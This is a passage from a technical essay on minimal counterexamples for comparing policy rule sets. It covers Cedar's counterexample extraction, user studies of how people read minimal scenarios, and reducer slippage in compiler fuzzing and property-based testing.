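Cedar requests refer to entities, such as users, courses and categories, which can have attributes and belong to one another. The solver represents these relationships as functions that give a value for every possible entity, including those unrelated to the request. In the example, the solver's answer puts the course in two categories, "CS" and "All", and makes "All" a member of itself, which Cedar does not allow.

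The conversion has two phases. The first repairs the memberships by keeping the solver's values for entities that the policies can reach from the request and making every other entity a member of nothing, so "All" no longer belongs to itself. The second builds a finite request and a list of entities with their attributes and memberships. A proof guarantees that the result is well formed and still violates the property the analysis checked.

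The counterexample for the platform is a request by a user called Alice to take "Lean 101", a level-100 course that belongs to "CS" and "All". It is not minimal, because the policy would give the same verdict without "All". SymCert describes no step for removing the extra category. Cedar's *Extracting strongly well-formed counterexamples to verification queries*, which documents the conversion, requires the counterexample to be valid and well-formed but sets no condition on its size. Cedar's documentation gives no size condition for the preceding solver call either, which checks whether the formula has a solution and returns a counterexample if it does.

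Some of the clutter is required for a request to be well-formed. The entity list must include every entity that the policies name, because a missing one could cause an error when Cedar evaluates the policies. If the policies name 50 categories, the counterexample contains all 50, even if only one affects the verdict. A reducer could remove the categories' unnecessary memberships and optional attributes but not the categories themselves, though a tool could still hide them from the reader.

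The speed of the analyses suggests that minimization would be practical. For each of eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. Ten such queries in a row would take about 0.6 seconds. Ten could be enough for the repeated search for a proper subset, although the added constraints might make some queries slower. The analyses found two issues in each of three applications, including policies that another policy had made redundant. AWS runs a version of the analyses in production.

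## Studies of people reading minimal scenarios

Designers of reducer benchmarks count facts, rows and tests because they expect smaller cases to be easier to understand. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a theoretical paper on how hard explanations are to compute, calls it "a common assumption in the literature" that smaller explanations are more meaningful. Few studies have tested this assumption by giving people minimal cases to work with, and their results seem to conflict.

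### RATest in a database course

In autumn 2018, Miao and colleagues offered RATest to an undergraduate course of about 170 students. One homework assignment had ten problems about a database of bars, beers and drinkers. An automatic grader ran each student's query on a large hidden database and reported which tests failed. RATest covered five of the problems. When a query was wrong, it showed the student a few rows from the hidden database and the results of both the student's query and the correct one on those rows.

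The researchers did not want to disadvantage anyone, so they made RATest optional for all the students. In total, 137 students used it, and they submitted 3,146 queries. On the three easiest supported problems, almost everyone got full marks with or without the tool. The table gives mean scores out of 100 on the harder problems. In the last three rows, "users" are the 120 students who used RATest on the hardest supported problem, and "non-users" are the 49 who did not.

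| Problem | RATest available? | Non-users | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each bar, the drinker who goes there most often | yes | 92.38 | 97.98 |
| Drinkers who go only to bars that serve only beers they like (hardest supported) | yes | 89.80 | 94.40 |
| Drinkers who go only to bars that serve some beer they like | no | 88.34 | 93.57 |
| Pairs of bars where one serves everything the other does, and more | no | 85.46 | 85.42 |

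Students chose whether to use RATest, so the users may simply have been more diligent. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and respond by pointing to the last two rows. Users also did better on the third problem, which is very similar to the second, although they had no help from the tool on it. The fourth problem needs a different strategy, and the two groups scored the same on it. If general diligence explained the gains, users should have done better on the fourth problem as well.

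This is only a partial answer. Some students may have spent extra time on one kind of query, which would raise their scores on both similar problems whether or not they used RATest. The estimates are also imprecise. The reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 4.7 for the 4.60-point gain on the hardest supported problem, so that gain could be due to chance. The difference on the dissimilar problem has a standard error of about 5.8, so that comparison could miss a five-point advantage due to diligence.

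Starting early made a larger difference to students' scores than using the tool did. Students who first used RATest on the hardest supported problem three or four days before the deadline averaged 99.05 on it, compared with 86.70 for those who started on the last day. On the dissimilar problem, the averages ranged from 96.67 for the earliest starters to 64.66 for the latest. Miao and colleagues could not make the same comparison for non-users because they did not know when those students had started.

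In an anonymous questionnaire with 134 valid responses, 69.4% of students agreed or strongly agreed that the counterexamples helped them understand or fix their mistakes. This is some evidence that students benefit from a small counterexample that comes with the correct result. The study cannot show whether the small size helps, because no group received a large counterexample with the same information.

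### One case for two mistakes

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (Gilad, Miao and colleagues, 2022), suggests that a single minimal case may not be enough. It compared RATest's counterexamples with *conditional instances*, which replace particular values with variables and state the conditions the variables must meet.

In the main example, the correct query looks for bars that charge the highest price for a beer liked by someone whose first name is Eve. The wrong query accepts any bar that does not charge the lowest price, and any name that begins with "Eve". The smallest counterexample has Eve Edwards, who likes American Pale Ale, and three bars that sell it for 2.25, 2.75 and 3.50. Only the wrong query returns the bar that charges 2.75. This exposes the price mistake but not the name mistake, since "Eve Edwards" satisfies the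 name condition in both queries. A conditional instance for the price mistake requires the three prices to differ but does not fix their values, and a second one covers a name such as Evelyn.

The study had 64 participants, 42 undergraduates and 22 graduate students. Each participant looked for mistakes in two queries, using a concrete counterexample for one and conditional instances for the other. Each query had two major mistakes. The conditional instances also included example values, to make them less intimidating.

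Among the undergraduates, 31% found no mistake when using the concrete counterexample, compared with 19% after seeing one conditional instance. Nobody found both mistakes using the concrete counterexample, but 64.3% did after seeing a second conditional instance. Graduate students did better overall, but they also needed the second instance to find the second mistake.

The second conditional case illustrated a different mistake from the first, and no participant saw a second concrete case. Much of the improvement may therefore come from seeing two cases rather than from the variables. Two ordinary minimal cases, one for each mistake, might have worked just as well. Although the undergraduates found more mistakes with conditional cases, more than half preferred concrete ones and only a third preferred conditional ones.

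The researchers also describe a minimal case that they suspect is too simple to help. The student's query should find drinkers who go only to bars that serve some beer they like. RATest's counterexample has four rows: a drinker called Bryan, a bar called The Edge, Bryan's visits to it, and a beer that no bar serves. The correct query leaves Bryan out because The Edge serves nothing, but the student's query returns him. The case proves that the student's query is wrong but gives little idea of how it should account for the beers people like.

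### Students who banned only self-loops

The most discouraging results come from *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017). The studies ran in the labs of an advanced logic course at Brown University, with more than 60 students who were learning Alloy. The first study was about *reference counting*, a way of managing computer memory that frees a memory cell once nothing refers to it.

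Reference counting fails to free some unreachable cells. If two cells refer to each other, neither count falls to zero, even when the program can no longer reach them. In effect, a specification that frees cells with no references disagrees with one that frees every unreachable cell. They disagree on unreachable cycles of any length, and the smallest is a *self-loop*, a cell that refers to itself.

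The students had to write a constraint that would make the method complete by ruling out cycles. One group saw only minimal counterexamples, while the other saw only maximal ones, the largest the tool could produce within a set limit.

| | Minimal counterexamples | Maximal counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to ordinary Alloy output | 28 | 10 |
| Stayed | 7 | 15 |
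| Ruled out all cycles | 3 | 2 |
| Ruled out only self-loops | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed something irrelevant | 1 | 8 |

Danas and colleagues think the three students in the minimal group who banned only self-loops did so because the examples drew all their attention to self-loops. Five students in the maximal group made the same mistake, even though their examples also had longer cycles. Their first example contained three prominent self-loops, and Alloy draws a cycle of two cells as a single line with an arrowhead at each end, which is easy to overlook, so the display may have contributed to the mistake.

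These numbers are too small to show which kind of counterexample leads to better fixes. If the kind made no difference, a split at least as unlikely as three of seven against two of 15 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The participants who stayed may also have differed from those who left. Of everyone who started, 9% of those given minimal examples and 8% of those given maximal ones are known to have found the general fix.

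The dropout rates are more informative. Four-fifths of the minimal group gave up on its output, compared with two-fifths of the maximal group, and many students said in the lab that the output frustrated them. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. However, the group sizes depended on the lab section sizes, so students who sat together may have seen the same output and influenced each other's decisions to switch.

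### Highlighting the rules responsible

A reader of a minimal scenario still has to work out which rules produced the verdicts. Unsatisfiable cores and provenance can both help. When no scenario satisfies a set of rules, an *unsatisfiable core* is a subset of those rules that conflict on their own. Provenance identifies the rules that make a particular fact true or false in a given scenario.

Danas and colleagues compared the two with a puzzle about a cat called Kitty Bacon. Three rules keep him out of the Cool Cat Club:

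- No cat is its own friend.
- A cat's connections are the other cats it can reach through friendships.
- The club consists of Kitty Bacon's connections.

The best fix is to change the third rule so that the club also includes Kitty Bacon. Counting him among his own connections would also let him in, but it would break the definition of connections that the students worked on earlier in the lab.

The unsatisfiable core highlighted all three rules. Provenance gave two shorter explanations, neither of which included the ban on self-friendship. The table shows which rule students chose to edit.

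| Rule edited | Core (28 students) | Provenance (35 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Club membership (correct) | 22 (79%) | 23 (66%) |
| Definition of connections | 0 | 6 (17%) |
| Ban on self-friendship | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| None | 5 (18%) | 6 (17%) |

The researchers had expected provenance to work better because it was more focused. The extra highlight affected how students explained the problem, since half of the core group blamed the ban on self-friendship, compared with 26% of the provenance group. Yet nobody in the core group made the harmful change to the definition of connections. Danas and colleagues suspect that the "unnecessary" rule made students consider the whole specification and notice what that change would break. The difference of six students to none is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study did not test this explanation.

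Paid crowd workers did better with provenance than with the core. They read two simpler specifications in plain English, one for an address book and one for a grade book. The analysis included only the 60% who had done well enough in a training phase. They were given a situation that the rules forbade and had to pick the rule that forbade it. On the address book, 54% were right with provenance and 18% with the core. On the grade book, 73% were right with provenance and 43% with the core.

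The crowd workers only had to find the rule, and a shorter list gave them fewer rules to choose from. The students had to change a rule without damaging the others, so seeing a rule that was not at fault could help them. Even a short list did not ensure that the workers found the rule. Provenance highlighted a single rule in the address book, and 46% of the workers chose a different one.

### Scenarios that break a rule

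In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (2022), Dyer, Nelson and colleagues tested whether people learn more from several scenarios at once, and whether including *negative* scenarios, which break a rule, helps. They recruited 848 people online. Participants looked at scenarios without seeing the rules behind them, then judged whether eight new scenarios were valid. Anyone who made a mistake could study the scenarios again and retake the test. Finally, participants picked out the four real rules from a list of eight.

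The basic display showed 12 valid scenarios, one at a time. Other groups saw three or six valid scenarios together, and this made almost no difference to their scores. In another version, every third scenario was a negative one, which broke exactly one rule and was labeled as invalid. The table gives average scores on the first test for that version and the basic display.

| Subject of the scenarios | Valid scenarios only | Every third one negative |
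|---|---|---|
| Blobs singing to one another at a meal | 69% | 77% |
| A family of blobs cooking dinner | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route between stations | 72% | 76% |

Only the gain for the family dinner was statistically significant. In each of the two studies with blobs, one person in the basic group got a perfect score on the first test, compared with eight or nine in the group with negative scenarios. The final task, picking out the rules, showed no clear effect.

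One version let participants switch between a negative scenario and a very similar valid one. This lowered scores for the singing blobs. For the spaceship, whose scenarios were more complicated, it gave the best results of any display, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant. To find out why the switch seemed to help with some scenarios and hinder with others, Dyer and colleagues asked students with Alloy experience to think aloud as they worked. Six of the seven sessions produced usable data. Students with the switch tended to find the rules faster and with less frustration. Those who saw unrelated positive and negative scenarios side by side assumed that each group of scenarios was meant to illustrate one particular rule, and looked for connections that were not there.

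A reducer outputs a single case, which gives a reader even less to compare. For two specifications, the equivalent of the paired display would be a distinguishing scenario next to a near miss. This comparison could be less useful to a policy owner, who can usually read the rules, than it was to these participants, who were learning hidden ones.

The singing and family versions had the same logical structure and differed only in their stories. But on one question in the first test, the share of correct answers from people using the basic display differed by 40 percentage points between the two versions. Participants probably had expectations about parents and children that they did not have about singing blobs.

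### What people prefer, and whether it helps them

*User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (Danas, 2016), a master's thesis about minimal counterexamples, also found that wording mattered a great deal. In one experiment, crowd workers had to choose the right fix for a faulty specification. With a minimal counterexample, 62.5% succeeded when the specification described a catalogue, but only 40% when the same specification described web pages. Averaged over three wordings, the success rate ranged from 40% to 49% across the four kinds of counterexample and was highest for minimal ones.

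A later experiment with a more precise translation compared minimal counterexamples with the tool's ordinary output. On a grade book, workers with minimal counterexamples needed an average of 2.49 attempts to find the faulty part, and workers with ordinary output needed 3.59, a statistically significant difference. On an address book, the averages were 4.15 and 4.38, and the difference was not significant. The address book was the harder task, which does not fit Danas's suggestion that minimal counterexamples help more with difficult tasks. Workers spent about a minute and a half on each task, which Danas takes as a sign that many did not read the examples carefully.

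About two dozen undergraduates trained in Alloy did the same tasks and also had to repair the specifications. Minimal counterexamples gave them no significant advantage on either the tasks or the repairs, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group this small.

People were also divided over which cases they wanted to see. When 200 crowd workers ranked four counterexamples by how useful they were for understanding the problem, a large one received 66 votes in the final count and the minimal one received 63. In a survey of 18 experts, 57% wanted to see the minimal scenario early for a conference-reviewing system, but 83% wanted one with a few extra facts. Some valued seeing only what was necessary, while others felt more confident with a larger example.

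More recent work also suggests that people do not always want the smallest explanation. In an experiment reported in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), participants' explanations for inconsistencies between statements usually implied changing more beliefs than necessary. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms, but adds that shorter explanations often still seem better. Neither paper tested whether people could repair a set of rules.

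There is little evidence from industry. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), 13 participants at Bosch compared a verification tool's raw output with an explained counterexample. All 13 agreed, at least somewhat, that the explanation could save time. This was their own estimate, and it was about the explanation, not the size of the counterexample.

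### Why the studies seem to conflict

The RATest students and the Alloy students both received minimal cases, but they had different information and different tasks. RATest showed what the correct query returned, so a student could see which row was wrong. The students also knew the structure of the database the rows came from. The Alloy students saw a cell that was never freed and had to work out which other situations would cause the same failure.

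Each student in the database course was repairing one query and could keep trying. Those who solved the hardest supported problem made an average of 7.46 attempts first. If a fix was too narrow, the grader could reject it and RATest could produce another counterexample. In the Alloy study, the researchers judged a single constraint that had to cover cycles of every length. The examples showed only the shortest cycle, and three of the seven students who stayed wrote a constraint that covered only that cycle.

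A cycle of two cells is also minimal, since deleting either reference breaks it, but it is not the smallest case. Razor's ordering would rank it ahead of the self-loop, because the two-cell cycle does not rely on a cell happening to refer to itself. Showing minimal cases of different shapes might therefore have made the general problem easier to see, much as a second conditional instance helped the database students find a second mistake.

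For policies, the risk depends on what the reader has to infer. In the running example, the policy owner has a single question to answer about the three-fact encryption case. Now suppose one rule set permits every approved payment, while another forbids payments by employees who approve one another's payments in a circle. The smallest scenario that distinguishes them has one employee, who approves their own payment. If the policy owner responds by banning self-approval, two employees can still approve each other's payments.

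## Reports of shrinking to a different disagreement

A policy owner who reads too little into a minimal case is at least looking at the right disagreement. After slippage, they are looking at a different one and can't tell from the case itself that it has changed.

Holmes, Groce and Alipour (2016), in *Mitigating (and exploiting) test reduction slippage*, define slippage for programs with several faults. It has occurred if a test detects a set of faults F and its reduced version detects a different set F′. Slippage does harm when F′ lacks a fault in F, and it can help when F′ contains a new one.

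For specifications, the counterpart to a fault is an edit that turns one specification into the other. In the running example, B is A with two edits, an exception for encrypted files and a rule against urgent, unconfirmed requests. A scenario shows an edit if making that edit alone would change A's verdict on the scenario. The eight-fact scenario shows only the encryption edit, and the scenario reduced to "urgent" shows only the urgency edit. Reducing the first to the second therefore replaces the disagreement about encrypted files with one about urgent requests.

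If two people wrote the specifications independently, there is no such list of edits, so whether two scenarios show the same disagreement is partly a matter of judgement. Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013) concede in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* that what counts as a distinct bug is also partly a matter of judgement.

### The same eight facts in another order

ddmin took 13 tests to reach the three facts about encryption when "external" came first in the list. The table shows what happens when urgent, weekday, large file and signed agreement come first and the test checks only for a disagreement.

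| Test | Facts kept | A | B | Still a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | urgent, weekday, large file, signed agreement | permits | forbids | yes |
| 2 | urgent, weekday | permits | forbids | yes |
| 3 | urgent | permits | forbids | yes |

One fact is left, so ddmin stops. The encryption exception is gone, and the disagreement has reversed direction. Neither rule set depends on the order of the list, but that order determines which disagreement the policy owner sees.

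An unpinned solver that minimizes the number of facts returns "urgent" whatever the order. If a team gave it all 24 scenarios that A forbids and B permits, and the solver was allowed to use "urgent", it would return the same unrelated case 24 times.

### How often reducers slip

The term "slippage" comes from compiler fuzzing, which tests compilers on large numbers of random programs. Chen and colleagues collected thousands of failing programs for the C compiler GCC and for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. To find out which bug each program triggered, they tried to build a patched compiler for every bug, with only that bug fixed, and classified the remaining cases by hand. They could then compare the bug each program triggered before and after reduction.

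Holmes and colleagues later sampled some of the same SpiderMonkey tests. They also planted pairs of faults in a 225-line Python program for AVL trees, a kind of search tree that keeps itself balanced.

| Study | Failures | Tests | Slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GCC crashes | 2,501 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | GCC produces a wrong program | 1,298 | 15 (1.2%) |
| Chen and colleagues | SpiderMonkey | 2,603 | 23% |
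| Holmes and colleagues | SpiderMonkey | 113 | 3 (2.7%) |
| Holmes and colleagues | AVL tree with two faults | 7,500 | just over 8% |

Chen and colleagues' slippage count for GCC crashes excludes 13 programs that triggered two bugs before reduction and only one afterwards. Under the 2016 definition, they are slippage.

The cases where GCC produced a wrong program are the closest match to a pair of specifications, because the failure is a disagreement between two compilers. Regehr's *C-Reduce and Frama-C* gives a script for reducing such cases. It runs the programs that two compilers produce and checks that their outputs differ, without specifying what either output should be. His script for crashes requires a particular error message. The slippage rate for wrong programs was 1.2%, but GCC was a mature compiler with few bugs to slip to. Two policies in the middle of a revision may differ in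 many more places.

The two SpiderMonkey rates differ too much for chance to explain. Holmes and colleagues attribute the gap to the reducers. Theirs deleted whole lines, while the 2013 reducer also deleted single characters and applied simplifications specific to JavaScript. The stronger reducer produced smaller cases and lost the original bug more often.

Averages also hide how unevenly harmful slippage is spread across fault pairs. In another experiment with the AVL tree, only 8% of fault pairs had any harmful slippage, but for some of those pairs up to 83% of the tests slipped. If a team's two specifications resembled such a pair, one of their disagreements would rarely appear in a reduced case.

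Developers of property-based testing describe the same problem without measuring it. Hypothesis' *When multiple bugs attack* gives the example of a test checking that a list's mean lies between its smallest and largest elements. The test can fail because of infinite values or rounding errors, but shrinking leads to the empty list, which has no smallest element, so the test itself raises an error. The developer noticed a lot of slippage between several types of error while working on support for Pandas, a Python library for data tables.

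The empty list could also count as an invalid input. In *Can you make it smaller?*, MacIver describes slippage and invalidity as "secretly" the same thing, because in both cases the test accepts something its author did not want.

### Why common disagreements absorb rare ones

Chen and colleagues describe reduction as a path through the space of programs towards smaller ones. If the path crosses a region where another bug causes the failure, that bug can "hijack" the reduction. They hypothesize that this happens more often in a buggier program, which would explain why reductions slipped so much more with SpiderMonkey than with GCC.

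Some bugs also occupy far more of the space than others. In the same study, the fuzzer triggered some bugs thousands of times more often than others. Hughes (2013) reports in *QuickCheck at Work* that in industrial projects there is usually a "most likely bug" and that other bugs tend to shrink to it.

In the running example, we can count how much of the space each disagreement occupies. The table groups the 72 distinguishing subsets of the eight facts by size.

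| Number of facts | Encryption: A forbids, B permits | Urgency: A permits, B forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 7 |

In large scenarios, the specifications disagree mostly about encryption, because "confirmed" is usually present and keeps B's urgency rule from applying. With only four facts, urgency accounts for 16 of the 20 disagreements. ddmin goes straight from eight facts to four, so it can easily switch to the urgency disagreement. Deleting one fact at a time leads first to seven facts, where the only disagreement is about encryption, and the shrinking never leaves that disagreement.

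A disagreement that needs few facts therefore appears in many scenarios and survives deletions that would end one that needs more. After a slip, the reducer cannot return to the original disagreement, because it only deletes facts and the ones about encryption are gone. Holmes and colleagues suspect that slippage mostly leads to faults that are easy to detect, but note that nobody had hard data on this.

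### Pinning the direction or the rules

There are four main remedies. The table applies each to ddmin with the reordered list.

| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the direction | the three encryption facts, in 14 tests | does not stop slips within one direction |
| Pin the deciding rules | the same, in 14 tests | needs access to the rules, and may block deletions |
| Shrink every disagreement met on the way | encryption and urgency, in 16 tests | more cases to read, and misses disagreements the reducer never meets |
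| Exclude the known disagreement and restart | urgency in 3 tests, then encryption in 14 | a second reduction, and someone must describe what to exclude |

Requiring the shrunk scenario to preserve the direction of the disagreement adds almost no computation, because the test already computes both verdicts. With the reordered list, ddmin's first candidate fails the direction check because A permits it and B forbids it. The other half (external, personal data, encrypted, confirmed) passes, and the rest of the run matches the ordinary ddmin trace.

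Preserving the direction of a disagreement does not stop a solver from switching to a different disagreement with the same direction. Suppose A also forbids sending large files at weekends, and B has no such rule. The original request came on a weekday, so this rule did not apply to it. But deleting "weekday" makes it a weekend request, which A forbids and B permits, just as they did with the original. A solver required only to preserve the direction therefore returns "large file", where the disagreement comes from the weekend rule.

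QuickCheck's method of restarting from the top of the list also shrinks the scenario to a different disagreement. It removes "urgent", "confirmed" and "weekday", and can then remove "external" because the weekend rule alone now forbids sending. ddmin happens to avoid this in both orders tried here.

A test that also requires A's original rule to apply would reject that deletion. The remaining case must then have an external recipient and personal data, and B can permit the sending only if the file is encrypted. The test cannot also require a particular rule of B's to apply, because B permits whatever its rules do not forbid.

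Pinning the rules requires a specification that reports which rules applied. Without such a report, a reducer could switch rules off to see which ones the verdict depends on. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) does something similar for compilers. For each failing program, it finds a minimal set of optimizations that still reproduces the bug, and uses these sets to help tell bugs apart. Doing this for policies would add several runs to every test.

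Program reducers usually preserve the symptom of a failure instead. MacIver describes the rule in Hypothesis, that the same type of error must come from the same line of code, as "reasonably robust to slippage". *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) reports that for internal errors in Mopsa, a tool that checks programs without running them, it is enough to preserve the error's name and message. Mopsa's developers also reduce programs on which two configurations of the tool contradict each other, a failure that produces no message to preserve. Typically, only one of the two configurations contains the faulty component.

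A reducer that requires a specific message can still accept a useless case. A person reporting a bug in the proof assistant Coq can write a script that prints "bug remains" whenever the bug appears. A reducer that looked only for those words could shrink the whole file to a command that prints them. The minimizer in *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022) therefore leaves the part of the script that produces the message unchanged.

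### When the pin is too tight

Users of afl-tmin, a reducer for inputs that crash a program, ran into the opposite problem. In *afl-tmin crash mode*, Wilk (2017) describes an input that made a program free the same memory twice, which can be a serious security flaw. afl-tmin shrank it to one that crashed the program with an "unexciting null pointer dereference" instead.

Michal Zalewski, the tool's author, suggested also requiring the program to follow the same execution path as before. This stopped the slippage, but Wilk found that the tool now "doesn't minimize much". He settled on a looser condition, which accepted any crash with the same signal as the double free. He noted that a less interesting bug could produce the same signal, but the condition had worked well enough so far.

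The exact-path requirement later became optional. *Env Variables*, part of the documentation for the successor AFL++, says that requiring exact paths makes minimization less useful but may keep the tool from "jumping" between crashes in very buggy software.

An equivalent pin for rules would require every condition in A and B to keep its original truth value. On the eight-fact scenario, the reducer could then delete only the weekday, the large file and the signed agreement. "Urgent" and "confirmed" would have to stay because B's second rule mentions them, even though that rule had no part in the disagreement. The policy owner would get five facts instead of three and have to work out which of B's two rules was involved in the disagreement.

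Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* warns against requiring a reduced test to reproduce the exact failure output when that output contains an input value or a memory address. A payment policy has the same problem if its explanation reads "4,312.50 exceeds the limit". A reducer that had to preserve that text could never replace the amount with a rounder one.

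Requiring a shrunk test to produce the same failure output can also be both too strict and too loose. The 28 SpiderMonkey bugs that Chen and colleagues studied produced 300 different failure outputs, and only four of the bugs had an output that identified them uniquely. The requirement would reject deletions that changed the output but still triggered the same bug, and it would still allow shrinking to end on a different bug with the same output.

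### Shrinking each disagreement separately

Since version 3.29.0, Hypothesis has shrunk every failure it meets instead of trying to stay on one. It groups failures by error type and line, and keeps the simplest example found so far for each group, including any it finds while shrinking a different failure. It continues until it cannot shrink any of them further. In the test of the mean, the user sees both a list containing an undefined number and the empty list.

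The developer first planned only to prevent slippage, but a reviewer questioned whether that was the right goal. Before the change, users had to fix the failure Hypothesis showed them and rerun the test to see the next one, so they fixed bugs "in Hypothesis's priority order rather than yours".

A reducer for specifications could sort disagreements by direction or by deciding rule. With the reordered list, the first candidate the reducer tests shows the urgency disagreement. The reducer stores that candidate, runs 13 more tests on the encryption disagreement, then returns to the stored candidate and needs only two more tests to reduce it to "urgent". The policy owner gets two short cases and can decide which to settle first.

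With the original order, though, none of ddmin's 13 candidates contains "urgent", so the same reducer would report only encryption. Its list of disagreements depends on which candidates it tries, so the list may be incomplete.

Hypothesis also sorts failures coarsely. Infinite values and rounding errors make the assertion about the mean fail on the same line, so Hypothesis treats them as one failure and shows a single example. The developers accept this because any two failures it does separate are different enough to be worth showing. Sorting disagreements by direction would also merge the disagreement about encryption with the one about the weekend rule.

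### Excluding what is already known

Another approach is to accept the slip, record it and start again without it. Hughes recommends adding a precondition to the property so that the most likely bug can no longer occur. These preconditions document the system's known limitations.

In the running example, the precondition would skip scenarios that are both urgent and unconfirmed, and reducing the eight facts again would lead to encryption. A precondition that skipped all urgent requests would also exclude the original scenario.

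In *Find More Bugs with QuickCheck!*, Hughes, Norell and Smallbone (2016) automate the idea by steering the generator away from bugs it has already found. In three settings, their method avoided rediscovering bugs more successfully than Randoop-style testing.

No precondition is needed if the policy owner can settle the known disagreement right away. Hypothesis saves every successful step of a reduction and replays the steps on the next run. MacIver explains that if a reduction switched to a different bug, it resumes from the point of the switch once someone has fixed that bug.

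Holmes and colleagues propose two methods that need no description of the known fault. Their *blocking* method deletes parts of the reduced test from the original test and runs ddmin on the remainder if it still fails. In the running example, it would delete "urgent" from the eight facts. A and B still disagree on the other seven, and ddmin can now reach only the encryption case. The other method runs ddmin several times, trying deletions in a random order each time.

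To save time, blocking assumes that the test is monotone, so it can miss cases when rules have exceptions.

### Slippage as a way to find more disagreements

In *afl-tmin creating new crashes from fuzzed inputs*, Zarzyński (2017) reports that afl-tmin shrank a 1,449-byte input to 10 bytes, but the smaller input triggered a different memory error. He welcomed the slippage as an "extra crash for free", though he also asked for a way to preserve the original crash.

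Holmes and colleagues argue more systematically that if a reducer returns several cases for each failing test, slippage can reveal faults that the original test did not detect. The table gives their averages for the AVL tree programs, each of which had two faults.

| Method | Time | Faults detected | Cases to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | | 1.08 | 1 |
| One run of ddmin | 0.41 s | 1.05 | 1 |
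| Blocking | 2.79 s | 1.14 | 2.9 |
| Ten randomized runs of ddmin | 4.24 s | 1.11 | 1.9 |

A single run of ddmin detects fewer faults than the unreduced tests do, even counting the new ones it finds by accident. The other two methods detect more, but the gain is small for the extra time and reading they require.

The 113 unreduced SpiderMonkey tests triggered eight distinct faults. Running ddmin once per test left seven, while blocking found eight and the randomized runs found ten. On almost 70% of the tests, no version with something blocked still failed, so blocking had nothing to reduce.

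The methods were less reliable at recovering a particular fault that reduction had lost. On the AVL tree, blocking recovered it for 56% of the slipped tests and randomized runs for 33%. Of the three SpiderMonkey tests that slipped, blocking recovered none and randomized runs recovered one. A pin is therefore a better choice for someone who needs to explain one specific disagreement.

In *Reducers are Fuzzers*, Regehr started from a program that triggered no bug. He expanded a C++ program that prints "Hello World" to 550 KB and had a reducer shrink it, on the condition that it still printed the greeting. The reducer saved a copy of every candidate that crashed the compiler. After about a day, it had triggered six different internal errors in the compiler g++, four of them apparently new. A similar run on Clang violated 25 different internal checks.

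A policy team could do the same with a scenario on which both specifications agree, deleting facts and saving every candidate on which they differ. Commenters on Regehr's post objected that many of his crashes probably came from invalid programs, and compiler developers have little reason to fix those crashes. Policy owners could raise the same objection unless the reducer also checked that each scenario was valid. They would also need time to decide each case. Regehr said he was "a bit overwhelmed" by the 25 potential Clang bugs, and he had not reported any of them when he wrote the post.

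## Reports of shrinking that removes the explanation

A reducer can keep the original disagreement and still mislead a reader who assumes that the facts it removed were unimportant. It deletes any fact it can remove without ending the disagreement. Those facts can include a second cause or any sign of the disagreement's size.

### When either of two exemptions is enough

Suppose B exempts encrypted files and recipients with a signed agreement. The eight-fact scenario has both, and either one is enough for B to permit the sending. With the facts in their original order, ddmin drops the signed agreement in its first test and ends with the same three facts about encryption as before. If "encrypted" and "signed agreement" swapped places in the list, ddmin would keep the signed agreement instead.

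Pinning does not help. In both minimal cases A forbids the sending under the same rule, and B permits it because none of its rules applies.

The harm depends on what the policy owner does next. If they remove the encryption exemption from B, the two rule sets still disagree on the original scenario, so rerunning it reveals the other exemption. But if they add the encryption exemption to A, both rule sets permit the original scenario. Nobody then notices the disagreement about signed agreements until someone sends an unencrypted file under such an agreement.

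One way to look for missed causes is to delete each fact from the original scenario in turn and check whether the disagreement ends. Among the eight facts, this test identifies "external", "personal data" and "confirmed". It misses both exemptions, because deleting either one leaves the other in force.

Research on *actual causation*, which asks what caused a particular outcome, has a standard example of this problem. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) explains that the simple test of removing a suspected cause fails here because stopping only one arsonist does not save the forest.

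In the first part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl solve this by testing each match against a changed background. If the second match had not been lit, the forest would not have burned without the first, so the first match is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second match a cause too. A reducer does something similar when it deletes the signed agreement and then cannot delete encryption. Its minimal case shows that encryption was a cause, but does not rule out others.

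Halpern later revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In its example, an arsonist's match and a lightning strike would both have to change to prevent a fire, so each is only part of a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) adds a measure of responsibility, which here is one divided by the number of events in the cause, or 1/2 for each. If the fire had needed both the match and the lightning, each would be a cause on its own, with a responsibility of 1.

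On the eight facts, the revised definition gives four causes: the single facts "external", "personal data" and "confirmed", and the pair "encrypted" and "signed agreement". It therefore finds the exemptions, but each has a responsibility of only 1/2, while "confirmed" has 1. "Confirmed" scores higher because both rule sets would have forbidden the sending without it, so a high score does not mean that a fact explains how the rules differ.

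In practice, a policy owner can address this by listing all the minimal cases. This fits the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, which gives two possible explanations of the fire, one for each arsonist, when either match is enough to start it.

A solver can produce the list by finding a minimal case, adding a constraint that at least one of that case's facts must be false, and searching again. When the direction is fixed, the first two searches find the two exemptions and the third finds nothing.

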